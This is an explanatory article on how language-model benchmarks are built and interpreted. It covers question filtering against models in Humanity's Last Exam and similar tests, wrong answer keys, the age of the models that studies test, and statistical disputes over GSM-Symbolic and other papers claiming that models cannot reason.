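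Kiela and colleagues defend adversarial collection on different grounds. They consider the worst case more important than the average for a system that people will rely on in critical settings. They acknowledge that a test can become too dependent on its adversary, and suggest using several models with different designs. Such a test, they admit, is also not guaranteed to suit future models. Ideally, they write, an evaluation would combine adversarial and naturally occurring questions to measure both the worst case and the average.

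### Newer filters and automated failure search

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known recent benchmark filtered against models, but others use different rules. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI "co-scientists", discards a multiple-choice question only if both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answer it correctly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a stricter rule for its test of factual knowledge, which keeps only the questions that none of its filter models answered correctly. If two models each answer 60% of the draft questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the first rule keeps 64% of the questions, and each model scores 37.5% on them. The second rule keeps 16%, and both models score zero.

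The FACTS team filtered with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to avoid selecting questions with the proprietary models it wanted to evaluate. This removes the most direct unfairness, but the score still doesn't estimate how often a model answers users' questions correctly, even though the draft questions were ones that users frequently ask. The filter counted an answer as correct if it matched a provisional answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the provisional answer was wrong, a question would look hard whenever the open-weight models got it right, and later checks would have to catch the mistake.

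*ARCH-B* (2026) tests how models that read both images and text handle architectural representations. Its makers gave 2,200 candidate questions to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1, and kept the 1,013 that at most two of the four answered correctly. Of these, 610 were answered correctly by two models, 256 by one and 147 by none, so the four models averaged 36% on the questions kept. Their average on all 2,200 must have been between 57% and 71%, because at least three of the four answered each discarded question correctly.

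Automated failure search looks for questions that a model gets wrong, as model-in-the-loop collection does, but without human writers. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with benchmark questions that a target model fails and has a second model, the generator, write new ones. The program records which questions led to further failures and directs more of its search toward them, but it also tries unexplored topics. The generator can search the web and run code to establish the right answer. With 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks, the 12 target models failed between 31% and 90%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

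Each of these percentages is a share of questions produced by a search that was steering toward failure. The failure rates also depend on which model wrote the questions. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them, GPT-5.2 failed 32% on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31%. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, GPT-5.2 failed 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 56%. The two models therefore look about equal on the first set of questions, but GPT-5.2 is 10 points ahead on the second. Faulty questions also affect the rates somewhat, since a human audit found that about 6% of the reference answers were wrong.

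Huang and colleagues also ran the search on several generations of OpenAI models. The average failure rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of distinct groups of related failures fell from 16 to 5. This comparison over time is informative because each model faced a search with the same method and budget. But each question cost less than ten cents to produce, so even at a 29% failure rate, about $350 would buy a 1,000-question test on which GPT-5.2 had failed every question.

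### Checks for a filtered score

A reader needs to know which models did the filtering, and whether the model being scored is one of them or shares a base model with one. If so, its score reflects the filter more than the model's ability, and a narrow loss to an unrelated model is not evidence that it is weaker. Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not using the adversary, the model that did the filtering, to measure how difficult a test is.

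The number of tries matters as much as who the adversary is. In the second round of *Adversarial NLI*, about one statement in six appeared to fool the model. If every try had that chance of success, a writer with ten tries would fool the model on about 84% of passages. It would then be accurate to report either that about five in six attacks failed or that writers fooled the model on most passages. For an automated search, the equivalent information is the number of questions generated, the generator used and the rule for choosing where to search next.

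A reader also needs to know how many items the makers discarded and the exact rule they used, because models of very different ability can get the same score on a filtered test. If the makers publish only the final size of the test, a reader cannot tell from the score how much of the subject a model has mastered.

The last thing to check is the answer key, since wrong and disputed answers are more common after filtering. The best evidence about the key is a human score on the filtered items, from qualified people who did not help choose them. A human score on the unfiltered pool will be too high, as it was by about 10 points on SNLI.

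## Humanity's Last Exam as a worked case

The makers of Humanity's Last Exam published enough about its construction for a reader to apply most of these checks. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released the test in January 2025. They collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts in 50 countries. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes the process.

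### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Each question needed a short, checkable answer that nobody could quickly find online.

Contributors first had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no images. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since that might have been a lucky guess.

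The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to human reviewers. About 81% of attempts therefore failed, but the share of questions discarded is unknown, because contributors could change a question and try again, and one question could account for many attempts. The organisers encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and suggested changing the number of answer choices.

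The log still gives a rough idea of how the models did before filtering. Assuming the other 57,000 attempts all ended because the models did too well, the average success rate across all attempts was about 14% if only one of the six models was right on each of those 57,000, and about 81% if all six were. Even 14% is higher than any of the screening models later scored on the finished test.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mostly to help the contributor improve it. That left about 6,000 candidates. In the second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved questions from those rated good or outstanding. Scale AI reported that the first public release had 3,000 questions. The current public set has 2,500, of which 41% are mathematics and 24% are multiple choice. The organisers also keep a private set, which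 they can use to check whether a model has merely learned the public questions.

### The first scores

| Model | Used in the filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | no | 8.5% |

The organisers write that the low scores are "partially by design", because they tried to remove questions that existing models could answer. They attribute the scores above zero to chance variation in the models' answers, the regression toward the mean described earlier, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The multiple-choice questions have at least five options each, so a program that guessed at random on them and failed all the others would score up to 4.8%. Three of the four screening models scored less than that.

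DeepSeek R1's score is more informative because R1 wasn't used to filter the questions. It scored 8.5%, so either most of the questions were difficult for models of that generation or many of the answer keys were wrong.

The *Nature* article also reports that the models were badly overconfident. GPT-4o's calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, was 89%. But filtering can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for each of 1,000 answers, and 900 are right. If a filter removes those 900 questions, the model has 90% confidence and 0% accuracy on the remaining 100. GPT-5 was not used in the filter and still had a calibration error of 50%, so some of the overconfidence is probably real.

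### How the gap reached the public

The abstract of the *Nature* article says the scores highlight "a marked gap between current LLM capabilities and the expert human frontier". It does not mention that the organisers had rejected questions the models could answer. The introduction does mention this, and the words "partially by design" appear later, next to the results.

Universities covered the exam differently. A University of Sydney commentary (2026) explained that the organisers had rejected questions AI could answer, and that low scores were the aim. A Texas A&M University news story (2026) presented the exam as "one of the clearest assessments of the gap" between AI and people. *AI has passed the test but not the exam* (Sandle, 2026) still used the contrast as its headline in June 2026. Readers will probably think of a university exam, where the examiner doesn't first remove every question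 the student can answer.

The size of the gap is also unclear because the article gives no human score. Few people could both translate a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone and say how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports, as two of the sample questions require. Comparing a model with "the expert human frontier" therefore means comparing it with about a thousand specialists, each answering questions in their own field.

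### Why the prize also rewarded wrong answer keys

Filtering raises the share of wrong answer keys, as in the earlier example of 20 faulty items in 1,000, and the prizes gave contributors a reason to submit questions with wrong keys. The check would reject a question that the models answered correctly if its key was right, but with a wrong key the same question could pass and win $5,000. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key that no model matched, 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed the check would have been faulty, or 16%.

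The human reviewers could have caught these errors, but the organisers' instructions excused them from fully verifying a solution if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025 preprint). Many of these questions would take a specialist much longer. After the release, the organisers offered rewards for reports of errors.

One faulty item concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts a draft if the two models are identical. In theory the rate is exactly 1. The answer key gave a rate below 1 because rounding differences in the hardware can make the two models disagree slightly, so a tested model that gave the textbook answer would have been marked wrong. The contributor had a point about real hardware, though, so "disputed"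 may be a better word than "wrong" for some of these keys.

### Estimates of the error rate

In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agents on the exam's biology and chemistry questions and found some of the answers puzzling. It estimated that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in those subjects had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. The estimate combined human review with AI-backed analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One of FutureHouse's examples was a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter. The listed answer was oganesson, of which only five atoms have ever been made. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is predicted to be a solid and that published figures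 for the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

The organisers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. They used several reviewers for each question and gave its author a chance to reply. If one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%. Most of the difference between 29% and 18% may therefore come from how many experts must object before a question is flagged.

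Each method has advantages. According to the organisers, sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled a question. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search would not find. But contributors have an interest in defending their questions, and a reader who wants a dependable answer key may prefer to drop any question that a competent expert disputes.

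The organisers' figure for the whole public set is lower, at 15.4%. Before the release, they had students from leading American universities fully solve a sample of questions, then discussed any apparent errors with the students and authors until they agreed. They removed or revised questions with similar problems and repeated the audit on a new sample. The *Nature* article gives the size of each sample as 200, so the 15.4% figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

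### A corrected version

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several AI models each attempted the question eight times. An internal team made the final decision, approving 668 questions unchanged, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score.

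The team then tested models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions, averaging five runs. In the table, "repaired" means the team changed the question or its answer. The scores on unrepaired questions are estimates calculated from the other results.

| Model | Original test | Corrected test | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after | Unrepaired questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
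| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | about 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | about 24% |

These scores also give a rough estimate of how many questions the team repaired. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the repaired questions and 7.8 points on the whole test. If the whole gain came from the repairs, the team repaired about 26% of the text-only questions. The scores of the other three models in the table give the same figure.

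After the corrections, all four models did better on the repaired questions than on the rest, and the difference was largest for Grok 4.1, the weakest of the four. One would expect this if many of the repaired questions were fairly easy and had passed the original filter only because the answer key was wrong.

The repairs themselves may also have raised the scores. The repair team used answers from AI models as supporting evidence, although experts made the decisions. If the new answer keys are biased toward answers that models tend to give, the corrected scores are somewhat too high. Clearer wording could also have made some questions easier. The ranking of the four models stayed the same, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

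By October 2026 *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, listed the original exam among its legacy evaluations. The firm's main index now uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge. Models answer them without tools, and their scores are not directly comparable with scores on the full exam. The exam's organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with corrections and new questions.

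Scores with tools, such as web search, need to be kept separate from scores without them. After the release, the organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search but not without it, checked each by hand, and removed those that were easy to look up. Scale Labs adds that some were replaced from a backup pool. Because of these removals, the exam probably understates how much search would help with ordinary academic questions. But the public questions and answers are online, so a model with web access might find the answers there.

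### From near zero to 40%

o1 scored 8.0% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4%, but o1 was used to filter the questions and Gemini 3 Pro was not, and their question sets differed slightly. Two DeepSeek models give a fairer comparison, since neither was used in the filter and both scores cover text-only questions. R1 scored 8.5% and the later V3.2 scored 24.9% on the original test. This 16-point gain is far too large to be chance, and errors in the answer key, if anything, made it smaller. Unless V3.2 had seen the public questions in training, the gain is good evidence that it can answer many difficult questions that R1 could not. The *Nature* article lists models released after the exam separately because they may have seen the questions.

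Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. None of the models that Zhai and colleagues tested did so on the original exam, although Gemini 3 Pro came close on the corrected version. A quarter of the text-only questions needed repair, so a score on the original exam partly measures how often a model agrees with a faulty answer key.

The rise is very weak evidence of improvement on ordinary academic questions. Leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, the undergraduate-level benchmark, when the exam came out, so the same generation of models could look very strong or very weak depending on the test. Suppose 1% of the questions students and researchers ask are as hard for models as those in the exam. An improvement from 8% to 40% on that 1% would raise the overall success rate by about a third of a percentage point. The models may have improved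 on the other 99% as well, but the exam does not test those.

The log of 70,000 attempts would be a better source if it includes each model's answers, because it covers questions from before the filter. It would still underestimate how well models do in ordinary use, since the contributors were trying to write questions that the models would get wrong.

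## Judging a paper that says language models cannot reason

Humanity's Last Exam gives its rule for rejecting questions. Papers about the failures of language models rarely have such a rule. Researchers choose a task, a model, a prompt and a scoring method, and then the words that describe the result. Even if each choice is reasonable, the conclusion can be much broader than the evidence.

### From five additions to a claim about reasoning

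*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on additions written in a made-up code. Each prompt gave a code word for every digit and sign, followed by the coded sum. In one prompt "what" meant 3, "is" meant 4 and "France" meant plus, so "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" meant 34825 + 6071. Each model tried the same five additions with five kinds of code words, ten times per version. Each cell of the table gives the share of correct answers in 50 attempts.

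| Code words form | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strings of random letters | 94% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| unrelated words | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| a statement | 82% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| a request for a longer text | 60% | 60% | 94% | 100% |
| a question with a one-word answer | 40% | 40% | 88% | 94% |

GPT-4o and R1 have identical scores in four of the five rows. That would be an odd coincidence, so the published figures may contain an error.

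The task suits its purpose. Every row uses the same arithmetic, so the fall in GPT-4o's accuracy almost certainly comes from the code words. But the team designed those words to mislead, so the scores don't measure how often models get additions wrong in ordinary use.

The choice of models matters just as much. o1 and V3 got 488 of their 500 attempts right, while GPT-4o and R1 got 367. A paper that tested only one of these pairs would have reported either that misleading words hardly matter or that accuracy collapses, depending on the pair.

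The prompt may also have contributed. The code includes the instruction "Answer in one word", and a model that obeys it cannot write out its working. De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that such phrases might test something other than how a model handles symbols. Scoring and design can be just as contentious, as in the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper on logic puzzles.

The paper generalizes most in its wording. Its subtitle is "When Reasoning Models Can't Compute an Addition", but o1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), got 247 of 250 additions right. All four models together got 855 of 1,000 right. The paper nevertheless concludes that "LLMs have no genuine reasoning capacities". Its evidence supports the narrower claim that misleading words can make some models add wrongly.

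A serious argument for the broader conclusion is that symbol names would make no difference to someone who really understood the code, so any effect of the names suggests that the model is relying on associations between words. But people's reasoning also depends on content and phrasing, and few would conclude that people cannot reason. The argument also gives little reason to doubt that o1 can reason, since its accuracy barely changed.

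### When later papers drop the conditions

A careful paper can still mislead readers if others cite it carelessly. Bowman describes one case in his essay on underclaiming. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that distracting sentences, added by a simple program to passages in the reading test SQuAD, fooled many models but not people. The best model they studied fell from 81 points to 39 on one altered set and 50 on the other. Two years later XLNet scored 69 and 77 on those sets, roughly halving the errors. Yet an award-winning paper from 2020 cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

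Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers on language model analysis from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. The sample was small, and the median lag was two years in a similar check of a conference later that year. The choice of model could change a paper's conclusion. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance and the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Bowman points out that researchers could have run most of their BERT analyses on DeBERTa without changing the method.

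Papers can also cite a philosophical argument as if it were an experimental result. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition, but notes that it implies nothing about how well a model will do on tasks carried out entirely in text. Later papers cited it as though it had found a defect in how particular models perform. The claim that language models "cannot reason" can be misread in the same way. If no test score would count as evidence against it, it is a claim about the definition of reasoning.

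Bowman's concern is partly practical. Some researchers may stress the limits of AI to discourage harmful uses. But a company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust experts who say it understands nothing, and may ignore them when they correctly warn that the system is biased.

### How old the tested models are

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured the lag on a much larger scale. They used an AI model to identify 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older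 and smaller model from the same company. The lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers do not say when the authors ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date six months before publication. If the tests were earlier, the best model at the time was weaker and the real gap was smaller. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Their authors may also have been more careful and chosen better models.

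Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to test weaker models than papers with positive ones, but their data did not confirm this. The lag between the models tested and the newest ones therefore isn't evidence that researchers pick old models in order to report failures. But the lag makes reported failures a less reliable guide to new models than reported successes. Bowman observes that developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next and try to remove failures, so an old success is more likely than an old failure to hold for a new model.

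A second measurement covers medicine alone. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average time from the release of the newest model named in a paper to the paper's publication rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median randomised trial, usually the most trusted kind of medical study, tested a model that was 21 months old. For preprints, which authors post before peer review, the median age was 3 months.

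Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials, because 62% of the trials tested a discontinued family of models and trials of families still in development lagged no more than other studies. That inference is weak, since a model is more likely to be discontinued during a slow trial than a quick one.

A finding about an old model can still be useful. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model named in each was typically about nine months old, but it warns that age alone does not show how durable a mechanism is. It is a problem when a paper draws a conclusion about present abilities from a much older system.

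### What a count of limitation papers shows

Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, searched almost 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025 and found 14,648 that discuss the limits of language models. Such papers rose from about 10% of all papers on language models in early 2022 to over 30% in early 2025. Reasoning was the most studied limitation overall. It ranked first in papers from the leading language-processing conferences and second or third in the larger collection of preprints, depending on the grouping method.

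The figure of 14,648 papers depends on a broad definition. Kostikova and colleagues first selected papers by keyword, then had Llama 3.1 70B rate each abstract from 0 to 5 for how much it discussed limitations. They counted every paper rated 3 or higher. Half of the 14,648 got a 3, the rating for papers that discuss one or two limitations without making them the main subject. Only 559 were rated as entirely about limitations. Compared with human raters, the model tended to overrate how much an abstract discussed limitations.

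Even a perfect count would not prove bias. Most medical papers are about illness, but that doesn't show that doctors exaggerate how ill people are. Researchers study failures to fix them, and many papers mention a limitation only to introduce a remedy. Kostikova and colleagues treat the counts as a measure of attention, not severity. Evidence of bias would have to come from missing results, such as experiments in which researchers looked for a failure, did not find one and published nothing.

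### What failure papers get right

Many failure papers correct claims that were too strong. Bowman calls hype a real problem and cites a prominent 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation. Later studies found that claim severely overstated. The 2017 attack on SQuAD was also a useful correction, because it showed how easily models with high scores could be misled.

Studying a failure under controlled conditions can also reveal its cause. In the reversal curse, for example, a model trained on "A is B" often cannot infer that "B is A". *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that researchers first saw this in GPT-style models, which learn by predicting the next word. BERT, which learns from the words on both sides of a gap, did not show it. This supports the explanation that training in one direction causes the problem. Researchers have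 tried several remedies, including training on reversed sentences. A failure whose cause has been tested is much better evidence about other models than a list of wrong answers.

Song and colleagues argue that many scattered failures form patterns of this kind. They sort failures by the type of reasoning involved and by whether they are fundamental, limited to one application or due to a lack of robustness. In several fields, reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, renaming variables in a program or rewording a moral dilemma can change a model's answer, even though the problem is the same. Similar results from separate teams are harder to dismiss as bad luck or a badly written question.

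But a collection of failures cannot show how common failure is. Unlike Kostikova and colleagues, Song and colleagues do not describe a database search or a rule for including papers in their survey. They acknowledge that the literature, and therefore their survey, may over-represent some kinds of failure. They also say that research in the area usually begins with simple tests that reveal a glaring failure, and that larger studies then check how general it is. The first stage is failure hunting, so it affects which failures a survey of the results includes.

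Many of the examples also come from old models. GPT-3.5 predicted that a woman looking at popcorn through a transparent bag would believe the bag held chocolate because it was labeled "chocolate". Song and colleagues note that GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many standard tests of this type, but small changes to a question can still mislead them.

A few of the examples are debatable. In one, a friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. The model had to choose Peter's most effective reply and chose an apology and a promise to improve, but the correct answer in the key was "Well, you're not exactly a pro either". Many people would probably choose the model's answer.

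The patterns may well be real despite these weaknesses. The best test would be to use a pattern to predict which new tasks a current model will fail, then report every prediction, including the wrong ones.

### A checklist for failure papers

1. Which model did the authors test, when, and with what settings? Gringras and Salahshoor found a test date in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could examine. Among those on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Bowman asks authors to add whether the model is much weaker than the best available.

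2. How did the authors find the task? Bowman's rule also asks whether they set out to trick this model or a similar one. If they did, the failure needs confirming on new examples that they did not choose for the model's mistakes.

3. What did the authors try and drop? If each of 20 tasks has a 5% chance of producing a striking failure by luck, there is a 64% chance of at least one. A plan registered in advance helps. Gringras and Salahshoor registered theirs, so readers can see that one of their main predictions was not confirmed.

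4. How did people do on the same task, under the same conditions? De Leeuw and colleagues call their additions very simple but report no human scores. People might also slip when the code words form a question, especially without pencil and paper.

5. Does the statistical test fit the experiment? The 50 attempts in each cell of the addition experiment came from only five sentences, repeated ten times. Repetitions of one sentence are not independent evidence about other sentences. o1's three errors could all have come from a single one, and even by the team's own test its drop from 100% to 94% was not significant.

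6. Does the conclusion name the conditions? Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A conclusion that fits the addition experiment would be that GPT-4o's accuracy on five coded additions fell from 94% to 40% when the code words formed a question, while o1's fell from 100% to 94%.

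## Two disputed papers on reasoning: GSM-Symbolic and The Illusion of Thinking

GSM-Symbolic (2024) and The Illusion of Thinking (2025), both by researchers at Apple, are among the best-known papers arguing that language models do not really reason. Both reported severe failures on tasks that look easy. Other researchers have since reanalysed the results or rerun the experiments, and the Apple teams have answered some of the objections.

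### New numbers in old school problems

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The problems are public, so models may have been trained on them. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 random questions from the test set and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. They also rechecked by hand any question that fewer than two models got right, a sensible guard against errors in the answer key.

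The team tested 25 models, 21 of them small or medium open-weight models and four from OpenAI. Besides the basic version, they wrote harder versions with one or two more clauses, and a version called GSM-NoOp with a clause that looks relevant but should not affect the answer. In one NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The intended answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

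The table shows the share of questions that five of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

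22 of the 25 models scored lower with new names and numbers than on the original questions, usually by a few points. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding the irrelevant clause lowered them far more than either change, by 67 points for Phi-3-mini, which is the source of the widely quoted drop of "up to 65%". Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt hardly helped some models, although a few weaker ones improved a lot.

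Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead replicate reasoning steps from their training data. The scores give some reason to doubt this. GPT-4o answered almost 95% of 5,000 newly generated questions correctly, so it cannot have been recalling the answers. It may have learned general solution patterns and applied them to new numbers, but many children learn to do word problems that way too. o1-preview did no worse on questions with two added clauses than on questions with none added.

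### The statistical critique

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) challenges the statistical analysis in GSM-Symbolic, starting with the variation between versions of the test. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst, and Mirzadeh and colleagues treated such gaps as a sign of fragile reasoning. But scores on any 100-question test vary by chance. If a model has a 79% chance of getting each question right, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The reported standard deviation for Gemma 2 9B was 3.0, lower than this calculation predicts, probably because the model consistently does well on some templates and badly on others.

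The drop from old questions to new ones has a similar problem. Each model's original score comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, and a drop of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found that three did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference.

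Two of those four differences probably come from a mistake in the published table. It gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests, the same score on the new questions, 25.6%, with the same standard deviation. On the original questions they had scored 50% and 33%. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a score, 74.6%. When another team reran the models in 2026, the plain Gemma 7B scored 47.7% on the new questions and the plain Llama 3 8B scored 47.4%. Someone seems to have entered the tuned models' scores in both rows. If so, the plain Gemma's drop of 24 points and the plain Llama's gain of 14 were not real.

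With 100 original questions, the test would miss most drops of 5 points, so a non-significant result for a single model doesn't prove that its performance held steady. Ivanova and colleagues therefore also looked at groups of seven models from different families. The overall decline was just significant for the largest model in each family (p = 0.047) and not quite significant for the smallest (p = 0.078). They call this weak evidence of a decline and point out that it doesn't identify the cause.

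One possible cause is that the new questions contain bigger numbers. In the paper's example template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the template's calculations right 82.1% of the time with the new versions' numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost in the experiment. For Llama 3 8B the difference was only 0.8 points, and one template may not be typical of the other 99.

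The irrelevant clauses survived the critique. Every one of the 25 models did significantly worse on those questions than on the originals.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the critics start from a different idea of reasoning. The team argues that someone who understands a problem will solve it every time, whatever names it uses, and that someone who doesn't will fail every time. They show that Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed renamed versions of questions it had originally got right. But regression toward the mean predicts this for any solver that sometimes slips, and such a solver may still be reasoning the rest of the time. The team accepts that people are not perfectly consistent either, but believes their inconsistency on such simple questions is extremely small. It gives no scores from schoolchildren to support this, and it concedes that its results are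 not significant under the critics' assumptions.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models and so had the individual answers, which Ivanova and colleagues had lacked. They fitted a mixed model, a statistical model that gives every template its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = difficulty of the template + v × (1 for a new version, 0 for the original)

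The log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. The term v is the effect of changing the names and numbers. To estimate the uncertainty in v, the team refitted the model 2,000 times on random resamples of whole templates, because the 50 versions of one question are not independent.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change when tested separately. After a correction for the number of tests, only phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still showed a significant drop. It scored 60.0% on the originals and 39.7% on the new versions. Its odds of a correct answer on the new versions were 0.23 times its odds on the originals, a drop that would turn an 80% chance into about 48%.

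The paper is a little too easy to read as finding no effect, given that 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions and the average score fell by 5.3 points. If the models' results were independent, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But all the models took the same 100 original questions. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model's score would drop at once, though there would still be a drop to explain.

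Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new versions contain larger whole numbers than the originals. They estimated each question's arithmetic load by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in it. A question with the numbers 44 and 58 has a load of about 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 has a load of about 5.4. For four of the eight models with significant drops, a higher load went with lower accuracy. When they controlled for load, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight.

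Mirzadeh and colleagues had dismissed arithmetic errors as the explanation. They checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. Over four steps, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the model's published drop was 8. The re-evaluation supports their conclusion for this model, since it found no significant effect of large numbers when it used the original prompt. Arithmetic was a much bigger problem for some of the other models.

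To find out what was going wrong, Długosz and colleagues gave the eight models four other prompts. Two used different wording, one of them with separate headings for the given quantities and the solution. The other two asked for a short Python program, so that a computer did the sums. The weaknesses turned out to vary from model to model:

- Phi-2 still lost 17 points when it answered under headings, but with the simpler of the program prompts it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions. Its weakness was apparently arithmetic with larger numbers.
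- Gemma 2B had a significant drop with reworded examples but not when it first listed each quantity, so it may have trouble keeping track of which number belongs to what.
- Llama 3 8B went from 55% to 21% on the original questions when the prompt was merely reworded, and it often returned nothing at all. It seems to have struggled to follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time.
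- Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B had significant drops only with the original prompt. The team found no explanation for these except learned patterns, which is what the Apple paper proposed for all language models.

These diagnoses come from scores alone, and the team presents them as hypotheses. A drop can also stop being significant without disappearing. For example, Gemma 2 9B still lost 5.5 points with one of the reworded prompts.

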